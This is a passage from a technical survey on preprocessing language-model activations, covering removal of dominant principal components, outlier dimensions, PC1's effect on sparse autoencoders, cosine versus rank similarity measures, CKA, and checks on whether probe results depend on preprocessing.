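Mu and Viswanath suggest removing the top D ≈ d/100 components, where d is the number of dimensions. In their main experiments, which used 300-dimensional vectors, they removed three components from word2vec and two from GloVe. They justify removal by noting that the top two components largely encode word frequency, which has little to do with meaning.

Mu and Viswanath also tested the processed vectors as inputs to four kinds of neural network on five text-classification datasets. They report gains in 34 of 40 comparisons, 2.32% on average, with D, the number of directions removed, allowed to vary from 0 to 4. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points with convolutional networks. The largest gain, from 52.8% to 76.1%, was on film reviews, where a simple recurrent network had barely beaten chance with the original vectors. They say a network could in principle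 learn the same operation, but training doesn't always find it. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from easier training, which is less relevant to a linear probe with a well-chosen penalty.

There is little reason to apply the d/100 rule to language models, where it would remove 41 components from a 4,096-dimensional activation. Often only one component dominates. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that PC1 accounts for 92.7% of the variance at layer 3 of Pythia-160M, and PC2 for 0.8%. The components after PC1 may also contain information about the label. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that a difference-of-means probe on the first 64 components has nearly the same AUROC as one on the full activations. This evidence is limited because a raw difference-of-means probe gives little influence to low-variance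 components anyway, but it suggests that removing 41 of those 64 would be risky.

### Outlier dimensions in fine-tuned models

The best evidence against deleting outlier dimensions comes from models fine-tuned on the task they are tested on. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) covers eight small models and five binary classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The tasks were sentiment, entailment, two kinds of paraphrase detection, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The researchers fine-tuned each model with four random seeds and took the highest-variance dimension of the sentence vector. They used 500 training sentences to choose a cutoff on that dimension and which class fell on each side, then classified the validation sentences using only that cutoff.

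| Model | Average of five tasks, full model | Average, one dimension | QNLI, full model | QNLI, one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 85.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 91.3% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 85.4% | 82.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 76.2% | 65.8% | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 90.1% | 69.7% |
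| DistilBERT | 80.5% | 63.9% | 86.5% | 66.1% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 92.8% | 59.7% |

A single dimension of GPT-2 does almost as well as the whole model, scoring 91.69% on sentiment against the full model's 91.77%. The top dimension does much worse in BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Pythia-70M, though another outlier dimension may do better. On QNLI, for example, BERT's fifth-largest outlier came within 0.56% of the full model. Results also vary by task, and Pythia-410M's top dimension scored only 47.7% on entailment, which is below chance.

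Part of this pattern follows from measuring variance on the task's own validation sentences, where any dimension that separates the classes gains variance. If two equally common classes have means m apart in a dimension and a variance of 1 within each class, the total variance is 1 + m²/4, or 5 when m = 4. Among dimensions of variance 1, this one would meet the paper's definition of an outlier, which is five times the average variance, and a cutoff midway between the classes would be right about 98% of the time. So the strong correlation the paper reports between a dimension's variance and its accuracy is unsurprising. The measurement can't explain the whole pattern, because the three largest outliers in GPT-2 were the same before and after fine-tuning, which suggests that training reused dimensions that were already large.

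The experiment shows that one dimension can be enough, but not that the others lack the information. BERT's performance fell little when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two outliers before fine-tuning, so the model could store the answer elsewhere. Deleting a dominant direction after the model has stored the answer there lowers performance much more. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) reports that evening out the activations of fine-tuned models also lowers performance, and attributes this to fine-tuning concentrating task information in the dominant directions.

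### Models that were not fine-tuned

Probing studies typically use models that have not been trained on the probe's labels, and in such models the dominant direction usually carries little of the information the probe needs. Delisle and Tan trained logistic probes on eight of these models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, to classify sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in product reviews, news topic and emotion. The probes used the average activation over the first 64 tokens at a middle layer. With the full activations, accuracy averaged over the four tasks was between 79% and 86%, depending on the model. Removing the first principal component (PC1) changed this average by at most 0.17 percentage points. Probes that used only PC1 averaged 38% to 40%. Guessing would give about 35% if all classes were equally common, and somewhat more otherwise.

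These results weaken the case both for and against removal, because PC1 held almost no information about the label and the probes did just as well with it in place. Removal is more useful for probes that can't adapt to scale, such as a raw difference of means, and for probes with a fixed penalty.

PC1 can still matter for other targets. Delisle and Tan also trained ridge regressions to predict properties of individual tokens, and measured R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing PC1 lowered R² from 0.949 to 0.739 for the logarithm of the token's position and from 0.551 to 0.192 for surprisal, which measures how unexpected the next token was. R² barely changed for the current token's frequency (0.933 to 0.919) and rose from 0.624 to 0.780 for the model's uncertainty about the next token. PC1 mostly marks the first position in this model, which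 probably explains the drops for position and surprisal. PC1 alone explained at most 1.4% of the variance in token frequency in any of the eight models, so Mu and Viswanath's reason for removing top components doesn't apply to PC1 here.

Removing dominant directions can also discard grammatical information. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) reports that removing them improved all three pretrained models it tested. But when the researchers grouped similar tokens, they found that the dominant directions within groups of punctuation marks and common function words carried information about sentence structure. Removing these directions left fewer tokens with a neighbour of similar grammatical role.

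### What PC1 does to sparse autoencoders

The most detailed study of PC1 removal is on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn directions called features. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layer of each of ten models, with several random seeds per model and at most 64 active features per token. Massive activations caused PC1 to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance at these layers.

Researchers usually score an SAE by the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained. PC1 can make that score look far too good. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, f₁ the unexplained fraction along PC1, and f₂ the unexplained fraction of everything else. Errors along PC1 and perpendicular to it add up, so

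f = w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂.

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error along it. Setting f₁ to zero gives

f₂ / f ≈ 1 / (1 − w).

When PC1 holds 97% of the total variance (w = 0.97), the factor is 1/0.03, or about 33, so an SAE that explains 99.5% of the total variance would leave about 17% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The factor grows quickly as w approaches 1, reaching 100 at w = 0.99. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w was 0.99888 and the measured factor was about 890, so SAEs that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33.0% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In Gemma-2-9B, where w was 0.69, the factor was only 3.3. The formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in every model tested.

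The same arithmetic affects the common practice of keeping just enough principal components to explain, say, 95% of the variance before probing. When PC1 explains 97% of the variance (w = 0.97), this keeps only PC1, and a probe on PC1 alone performed close to chance.

PC1 also distorts which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rises when they zero each one in the SAE's output. They counted a feature as matched if a second training run contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

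The cause is that many different sets of features can reconstruct the same direction. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0) and an activation is (a, 0). One run might learn the feature (1, 0) itself. Another might learn (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and use each with a coefficient of a/1.6, so that their second entries cancel. A third might use (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). All three reconstruct the activation perfectly, and the SAE's training objective limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't favor any of them. Zeroing one feature of the second run's pair breaks the cancellation and leaves an error of 0.375a perpendicular to PC1. When a is in the thousands, this error is large enough to make the feature look essential. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, deleting only the part of each top feature perpendicular to PC1 caused 88% to 100% of the damage of deleting the whole feature.

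The tilted pair needs coefficients that add up to 1.25a, while the aligned feature needs only a coefficient of a, so a penalty on coefficient size should favour the aligned feature. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's SAE raised sharing among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and error by less than 1% each.

This is compatible with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which found that unstable features have little individual effect on the model, though the two findings seem to conflict. The features that rebuild PC1 make up only about 1% of those in use, and over all features Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility. The correlation reverses only among the top-ranked features, which are the ones researchers tend to examine.

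### Training without PC1, and the alternatives

Delisle and Tan's remedy, bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each centered activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds PC1 back before passing the result to the model, because the running model depends on that component. In the models where importance and reproducibility had been reversed, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but only by 0.8–4.9% in the others. With bypass, inserting the SAE's output into the model did up to 44% less damage to its predictions.

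For an existing SAE, the researchers left features with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more to PC1 out of the ranking, which raised sharing to between 77.5% and 96%. The corrected rankings also gave more useful features. Editing five top features to switch a Pythia-1.4B prediction between "is" and "are" never worked with the original ranking, but worked 31.9% of the time with the corrected one.

Removing more than two components didn't help. In Pythia-160M, sharing rose from 4% with none removed to 86% with one and 90% with two, but was between 74% and 84% with five to fifty.

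Bypass made little difference to probe accuracy. With 20 selected SAE features as inputs, average accuracy over the same four tasks differed by less than one point between the standard and bypass versions of each model. As in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, accuracy can stay the same while the features the probe uses change.

Several other kinds of preprocessing address the same problem. This table gives the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 for three models. Each method could use up to 64 active features, except bypass, which used 63 plus the PC1 coefficient.

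| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.134 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Centering and normalizing each token | 0.138 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Whitening with slight shrinkage | 0.134 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| Training without high-norm tokens | 76.9 | 253.3 | 24.3 |

Whitening did about as well as bypass outside PC1, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. The last row shows the effect of masking extreme tokens in training but not in testing. On ordinary tokens alone, the SAE trained without high-norm tokens matched bypass in GPT-2 (0.134 for both) but was worse than the standard SAE in Qwen-2.5-7B (0.343 against 0.278). Both probes and SAEs should use the same mask in training and testing.

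### When dropping the first position is enough

If extreme tokens cause PC1's dominance, masking them should end it. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance without position 0, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
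| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its BOS token, dropping one position removes the problem. In Llama without the BOS token, extreme values evidently also occur at later tokens. The Gemma figure may reflect padding. PC1's share fell to 14.9% when the researchers excluded special tokens by identity instead of by position, as it would if left padding had moved the BOS token away from position 0.

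Masking tokens by norm can work where masking them by position fails. On Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded tokens whose norms were more than 5, 10 or 20 times the median. At layers 7 and 18, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens and cut PC1's share of the variance from over 99% to under 3%. At layer 30, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 reduced it from 75% to about 8%, but the cutoff of 20 removed nothing. The largest norms are closer to the median by then, so a cutoff that works in the middle of a model can miss the outlier tokens near the end.

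### Choosing for a probe

Masking should come first, because it excludes the tokens that carry the extreme values and loses almost no useful data when those values occur on a BOS token. If PC1's share of the variance, recomputed after masking, has fallen to a few percent, no dominant direction remains to remove.

If a dimension or direction still dominates on ordinary tokens, rescaling it is usually better than removing it. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) calls standardization essential for its probes, because without it their accuracy depended more on the scale of the activations than on what a probe could decode. Standardization reduces the influence of a large dimension but keeps it available to the probe if it carries the label, as it can in a fine-tuned model. Partial whitening does the same for a direction that isn't aligned with any one dimension, given enough data to estimate the covariance.

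Removing a direction makes sense when there are too few examples to learn how much weight to give it, or when it will behave differently in new data. In the two-dimensional example, the covariance-corrected probe falls from 87% to 61% if the correlation between the dimensions changes sign. A probe without the first dimension stays at 69% and is also unaffected by a shift in that dimension's mean. Projecting out PC1 doesn't protect against either change, because the remaining direction still mixes the two dimensions in the old proportions.

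You can check whether the removed part matters by comparing the held-out scores of a probe on the full activation and a probe on the remainder. Testing the removed part alone isn't enough. In the example, a probe on the first dimension alone scores at chance, yet deleting that dimension lowers the score of a covariance-corrected probe by 18 points, because the first dimension predicts the noise in the second.

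Removing the top components is only one way to choose which to keep. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a search that adds components one at a time, keeping those that help on a new dataset. With 8 to 15 components, a deception probe trained on the original data nearly matched one trained on the new data. The search needs labels from the new dataset, so it shows how well a probe could do with well-chosen components, but not how to choose them without labels.

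## Comparing representations by cosine and other similarity measures

A probe can learn a small weight for a dimension whose values are too large, but cosine similarity has no weights to fit, so nothing reduces the effect of a dominant dimension. Researchers learned much of what they know about outlier dimensions by trying to explain strange cosine values.

### Why random tokens look alike

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier model with recurrent instead of transformer layers. The average cosine between randomly chosen words was well above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. The paper therefore suggested that this high anisotropy is inherent to the process of adding context, or at least a by-product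 of it.

Ethayarajh used cosine to measure how much a word's vector changes with its context. The main measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between the vectors of one word in different sentences. A self-similarity of 0.95 suggests that context matters little if the average cosine between random words is 0, but a great deal if that average is 0.99. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine between random words. By the corrected measure, the vectors in all three models were more context-specific in higher layers, and those in GPT-2's last layer were almost as context-specific as possible.

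However, self-similarity is at most 1, so the corrected score is at most 1 minus the random-word average. When that average is close to 1, the corrected score must be close to 0, no matter how much context changes a word's representation.

### How one dimension sets the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine into a sum with one term per dimension. For two vectors u and v, dimension i contributes

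uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is a sum of one term per dimension, so averaging each term over random token pairs shows how much of the anisotropy comes from each dimension. If all 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would account for about 0.13% of the total.

Recall that one dimension in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have a standard deviation of 0.77. Take two unrelated tokens that both hold 180 in that dimension and independent values around zero in the rest. The other dimensions add about 767 × 0.77² = 455 to each squared norm and nothing, on average, to the dot product. The cosine is therefore

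180² / (180² + 455) = 32,400 / 32,855 ≈ 0.986.

Two unrelated tokens have a cosine of 0.986 with the large dimension included and close to 0 without it. If two tokens had a cosine of 0.5 over the other 767 dimensions, their full cosine would be 0.993. The full cosine therefore ranges only from 0.986 for unrelated tokens to 1 for identical ones.

Subtracting the baseline of 0.986 reduces the half-similar pair's score to 0.007, which looks like no similarity. Dividing that difference by 1 − 0.986 recovers the 0.5, so the ratio is a better correction here than the difference alone.

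Neither correction works if the large dimension varies between tokens. It probably does, because the average cosine that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in this layer was 0.884, not 0.986. If the value is 180 for some tokens and 20 for others, two unrelated tokens at 180 still have a cosine of 0.986, while two tokens at 20 whose other dimensions have a cosine of 0.5 score only 0.73, so the ranking of pairs depends mainly on the large dimension.

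Timkey and van Schijndel measured this reordering by computing the cosines of 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, removing the dimensions that contributed most, and recomputing the cosines. The last two columns show r², the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | r² without the top dimension | r² without the top three |
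|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

Removing one of the 768 dimensions in BERT and XLNet, or three in GPT-2, almost completely changes which token pairs count as similar. Removing dimensions from the static word vectors hardly changes this. The paper also gives values for removing five dimensions, but they equal the values for three in every transformer layer, so one of the two columns may contain an error.

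With five dimensions removed, the average cosine similarity between random tokens stayed at or below 0.25 in every layer of every model. When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated the self-similarity analysis without these dimensions, occurrences of the same word were clearly more alike than random words in all layers. The apparent loss of word identity in GPT-2's last layer therefore came mostly from a few dimensions distorting the similarity measure.

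The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity aren't the ones that most affect the model's output. Zeroing them in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predicted word probabilities.

Extreme tokens account for part of the effect. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa for pairs of tokens elsewhere. The sample used sequences of 128 tokens, so about 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. These pairs are too few to change the average cosine much, but they can dominate the variance of Euclidean distances, which are sensitive to norms. This may be why, after three dimensions were removed from layer 8 of GPT-2, the remaining dimensions explained only 0.7% of the variance in Euclidean distance. Masking the first position would probably have fixed much of that,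 but not the average cosine of 0.623 among the other tokens.

### Tests against human judgments

A less distorted similarity measure should agree better with human judgments. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs from four datasets in which people had rated how similar or related two words are. They averaged the model's vectors for each word over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, then measured how well the similarity of each pair's vectors followed the human ratings, with and without four remedies for the distortion.

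| Remedy | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean vector | Better in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardizing each dimension | Better everywhere except in early layers of BERT; the best remedy overall |
| Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven components | Generally better, but still poor in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
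| Comparing ranks instead of values | Better in all layers of all models, though often by less than standardization or component removal |

Centering failed in those two layers because it moves a dimension's mean to zero but leaves its variance alone. Continue the XLNet example, and suppose that the large dimension is 40 above its mean for half the tokens and 40 below it for the rest. After centering, two unrelated tokens have a cosine of about

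±40² / (40² + 455) = ±0.78,

positive if both are on the same side of the mean and negative otherwise. The average over random pairs is now 0, so the anisotropy seems to have gone, but one dimension still determines nearly every individual score. If the dimension varied by only 2 around its mean, its contribution after centering would be ±0.009, and centering would be enough. Average cosine is therefore a poor check on whether centering has worked. It is better to remove the highest-variance dimension from the centered activations and see whether the ranking of pairs changes.

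Standardization works in both cases because it gives every dimension the same variance. The effect of component removal depended on how many components were removed. The table shows results for removing seven, following the d/100 rule for 768 dimensions, but removing only one worked better in RoBERTa, and no number gave a significant improvement in GPT-2's last layer.

With the remedies applied, the later layers agreed with human judgments about as well as the middle layers, or better. Earlier researchers had found much worse agreement in the last layers and concluded that those layers were specialized for predicting the next word, but much of that decline evidently came from the similarity measure. The test covers only word meaning averaged over many contexts, so it provides little evidence about how well cosine compares single tokens.

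### Rank correlation

The idea of comparing ranks comes from Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019). *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* treats the 300 entries of a word vector as 300 observations of one variable, and two words are similar if their observations correlate. Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average entry and then takes the cosine. In GloVe, fastText and word2vec, that average is almost always near zero, so cosine and Pearson correlation nearly coincide, and both are sensitive to single outliers.

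Subtracting the average of a vector's entries from each entry doesn't help with an outlier dimension. In the XLNet example, that average is about 0.15, so the 180 becomes 179.85 and the cosine stays at about 0.986. Subtracting the mean vector would remove the 180.

Spearman correlation replaces each entry by its rank within the vector and then computes the Pearson correlation. In the XLNet example, the value 180 becomes rank 768 of 768 in both tokens and adds only 0.004 to the correlation. No dimension can contribute more than about three times its equal share. Unlike standardization, this method needs no reference set. However, a dimension that is always large still gets one of the top ranks in every vector, so some of the shared offset remains.

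GloVe vectors typically contain a couple of prominent outliers. On nine word-similarity datasets, rank correlation did significantly better than cosine for GloVe on three, with scores of 46.0, 34.3 and 52.8 against 40.8, 28.3 and 46.2, and tied on the other six. For word2vec, whose entries are closer to a normal distribution, cosine was never significantly worse than rank correlation and was better on two datasets. For fastText, Zhelezniak and colleagues found cosine acceptable for single words but not for averages of several words. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) recommends rank correlation for both GloVe and fastText. For GloVe, clipping the extreme entries before computing the cosine may also be acceptable.

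### Cosine and rank measures on newer models

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the most comprehensive recent comparison. It covers 19 models, 19 similarity measures without fitted parameters, and seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. Ten of the models are embedders, trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The other nine are plain language models without such training, from BERT to Qwen2.5-7B.

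Parupudi sorted the models by the share of total variance in their highest-variance dimension. In the ten models where this share was below 1%, the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the human labels. In the other nine, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 on average. Spearman correlation alone beat cosine by 0.053, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of many measures. Canberra distance, which sums |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) over the dimensions, beat cosine by 0.051. Each dimension adds at most 1 to this distance, however large its values are. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine.

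Across the 19 models, the share of variance in the top dimension had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gain from switching measures. Parupudi then removed principal components and recomputed the scores.

| Removed from the nine models with a dominant dimension | Score of cosine | Advantage of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.324 | 0.055 |
| Top component | 0.364 | 38% smaller |
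| Top ten components | 0.417 | 87% smaller |
| Ten random directions | little change | 10% smaller |

The control with random directions makes this fairly good evidence that the dominant directions cause the problem. But the 19 measures don't include cosine on standardized activations, which did best in Timkey and van Schijndel's test, so the study can't show whether a researcher should change the measure or rescale the activations.

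GPT-2 was the most extreme case. One dimension held 41% of its variance, random sentence pairs had an average cosine of 0.996, and the best alternative gained 0.148. Each GPT-2 vector was an average over a sentence's tokens. If those averages include the first token, some of that dimension's variance may reflect sentence length, through the b/T term described earlier.

#### Does anisotropy harm downstream tasks?

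Anisotropy usually hurts performance on tasks that use raw cosine. Removing the top ten components closed about a third of the gap between the models with a dominant dimension and the rest, whose cosine scored 0.602. The remaining gap does not measure the harm from anisotropy, since nearly all the better models were trained for similarity. In the models without a dominant dimension, removing ten components lowered the score by 0.014, so their top components carried useful information.

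Methods that fit weights are much less exposed, as Delisle and Tan's logistic probes showed.

A study's conclusions may hold even if it uses cosine. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recognize that an expression such as "eager beaver" has a meaning of its own. The raw cosines were high for almost everything. In BERT, "grey matter" had a similarity of 0.68 to its synonym and 0.92 to a random replacement. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores so that the similarity to random items became the lower bound, much like the ratio correction above. They also standardized the three most dominant dimensions of each layer and correlated the new similarities to synonyms with the original ones. Most of the correlations were above 0.85. The exceptions were BERT on Portuguese sentences with uninformative contexts (0.79)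 and Llama 2 on English ones (0.65). The researchers call this check preliminary. A correlation of 0.85 still leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, and one of 0.65 leaves 58%, so the Llama 2 result in particular could depend on whether the dominant dimensions are standardized.

#### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

The evidence is against the strong version of this claim. Ethayarajh found anisotropy in ELMo, which isn't a transformer, and Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a handful of dimensions caused most of the anisotropy in four transformers. Changes to the optimizer, the normalization or the attention gate, described earlier, can make outlier dimensions much smaller without making predictions worse.

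Parupudi adds two exceptions to the usual link between training and geometry. Multilingual BERT is a plain language model without a dominant dimension, while E5-Mistral has one despite being trained for similarity. Multilingual BERT is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test measures only variance, and a large shared mean can also cause anisotropy. Anisotropy therefore seems to be a common result of standard training, but it is uncertain how much would remain under other training methods.

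### Comparing whole representations

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure for comparing two whole layers or models on the same tokens. For each representation, you center the activations and make a table of the dot product of every pair of tokens' activations. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long vector. It is 1 if one representation is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

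Because CKA is a cosine of dot products, it weights each principal component by the square of its variance. Let sₖ² be the variance along component k. If you remove the first component and compare the result with the original, CKA is

√( sum of sₖ⁴ from k = 2 / sum of sₖ⁴ from k = 1 ).

In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) ran this comparison on synthetic data in which the variance along component k was proportional to 1/k². PC1 then holds about 61% of the variance but 92% of the sum of squared variances. The formula gives a CKA of 0.276, and the measured value was 0.27.

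The same weighting can make otherwise unrelated representations look nearly identical. Suppose the first token is extreme in two models, so that PC1 holds 97% of the variance in each, and the remaining 3% is spread over 100 components that the models don't share. Their CKA is still above 0.999 because the same token is extreme in both. As with singular values, masking the extreme tokens in both models fixes this, but centering doesn't.

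CKA can also be too high when there are few tokens. If two representations are independent random noise with d dimensions each, the standard estimate from n tokens is about d / (d + n). With 4,096 dimensions and 100 tokens that is 0.976, and with 10,000 tokens it is still 0.29. Raju cites earlier work on this bias, and a debiased version of CKA corrects it. Raju also cites findings that CKA can change a lot without a change in the model's behaviour, and that high-variance directions can dominate it even when the task depends on low-variance ones.

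Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each of two representations, often as 1 minus the cosine, and then correlates the two lists of distances. Using a rank correlation doesn't protect against an outlier dimension, because the dimension has already changed the order of the distances. Timkey and van Schijndel suggest that this kind of distortion may explain an earlier RSA result, in which a human-like bias in interpreting sentences appeared in GPT-2's middle layers but seemed to disappear in its last layers.

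Raju's own measure, split-half stability, applies RSA within one representation. It splits the dimensions into two random halves, computes the distances between data points from each half, and correlates them, averaging over many splits. A high value means that the two halves give similar patterns of distances. Removing PC1 from the synthetic data cut CKA to 0.27 but lowered stability only from 0.981 to 0.955. CKA compared the data with and without PC1, while stability compared two halves of the dimensions after PC1 was removed.

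Unlike CKA, stability depends on the coordinates. Rotating one synthetic dataset so that its axes were its principal components left CKA with the original at 1.000 but reduced stability from 0.903 to about zero. In language models, keeping 300 principal components gave a CKA of 0.993 with the full activations, but stability fell from 0.761 to −0.098. Storing activations as principal components to save space can therefore change the result of an analysis that uses random subsets of dimensions, even if CKA is almost 1.

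This matters for probes that use only some dimensions. Raju trained logistic probes on 100 random halves of the dimensions in each of 170 image models. After controlling for how well each model's features suited the task, Raju found that higher stability was associated with less variation in probe accuracy on five of six datasets. But how well the features suited the task predicted this variation more consistently than stability did, and the analysis covered only image models.

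### Cosine between two probe directions

Researchers also use cosine to check whether two probes, say one for deception and one for sycophancy, rely on the same direction. The result depends on which coordinates the weights are expressed in. Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and two probes fitted to standardized activations have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table shows these weights, along with the equivalent raw weights and steering directions, using the conversions described earlier.

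| Coordinates | Probe A | Probe B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized weights | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Raw weights | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | −0.98 |
| Raw steering directions | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | +0.98 |

The two probes are perpendicular, nearly opposite or nearly identical, depending on the row, although each probe's score on any given text is the same in the first two rows. A published cosine between probe directions is hard to interpret unless the paper gives the coordinates. If one probe comes from raw activations and the other from standardized ones, comparing them requires converting them to the same coordinates.

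A measure that doesn't depend on the coordinates is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same texts. With raw weights w₁ and w₂ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂).

The correlation between two probes' scores equals the cosine between their weights in whitened coordinates. This is the same as the cosine of the standardized weights if the dimensions are uncorrelated, but the two can differ when dimensions are correlated. For example, if two standardized dimensions have a correlation of 0.9, probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, but their scores have a correlation of 0.97.

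Conversely, two probes can have a cosine near 1 and still produce very different scores. In the two-dimensional example from the whitening section, the plain difference of means is (0, 1) and the covariance-corrected probe is proportional to (−0.09, 1). Their cosine is 0.996, but the difference of means has an accuracy of 69% and the corrected probe 87%, and within each class their scores have a correlation of only 0.44. The weight of −0.09 changes the scores a great deal because it applies to a dimension with a standard deviation of 10.

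An outlier dimension can also make unrelated probes look alike when they use raw difference-of-means directions. Suppose the positive texts in two datasets both contain more punctuation, and in each dataset the class means differ by 3 in a dimension that tracks punctuation. If the rest of each difference has norm 1 and the two remainders are perpendicular, the cosine is 9/10 = 0.9, although the probes share only the punctuation component. Their scores would also be highly correlated, because both probes respond to punctuation. You can detect this by recomputing the cosine and the correlation without the dominant dimension, or on texts with matched punctuation.

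The cosine between two probes is easier to interpret alongside the cosine between two probes for the same property. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so 0.3 can look like strong evidence of a shared direction. But with few examples, two probes trained on different halves of one dataset may also reach only 0.3, because most of each weight vector is noise. In that case, a cosine of 0.3 between a deception probe and a sycophancy probe wouldn't show that the two properties have different directions, since two probes for the same property would score no higher.

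## Testing whether a probe result depends on the preprocessing

Masking, rescaling and removal can all change a probe's score while the model stays the same, so a reader can't tell from a single AUROC how much of the score comes from the property being probed and how much from the preprocessing. Six tests help separate the two. They run on saved activations and take little compute, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for all of them. Each test should use the same training and test split as the main result.

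### Text length and the first token alone

The simplest test is to fit a classifier on only the number of tokens in each text. If its AUROC is close to 0.5, length is unlikely to explain the probe's score, although a raw token count misses the case where one class has both the shortest and the longest texts. Sorting the counts into a few bins catches that case. If the AUROC is close to the probe's, the probe may be relying on length or on content that correlates with length, and this test alone can't distinguish the two.

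*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that length alone separates plausible claims about methodology from specious ones with an AUROC of 0.81. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts length from the activations, projected out the regression's direction, and rebuilt the probe. The AUROC on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, which they take as evidence that the activations encode much more than length. But the regression weights give a direction for predicting length, not the direction in which activations shift as texts get longer, so projecting them out leaves some correlation with length. Even a correct projection might not be enough for a refitted probe. *Refit the Probe* reports that after a probe's direction was deleted, a new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. A test set in which the two classes have matched lengths avoids both problems.

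Length is only one surface feature. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) also trains a classifier on TF-IDF features (word counts weighted by each word's rarity), with the same cross-validation as its probes. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

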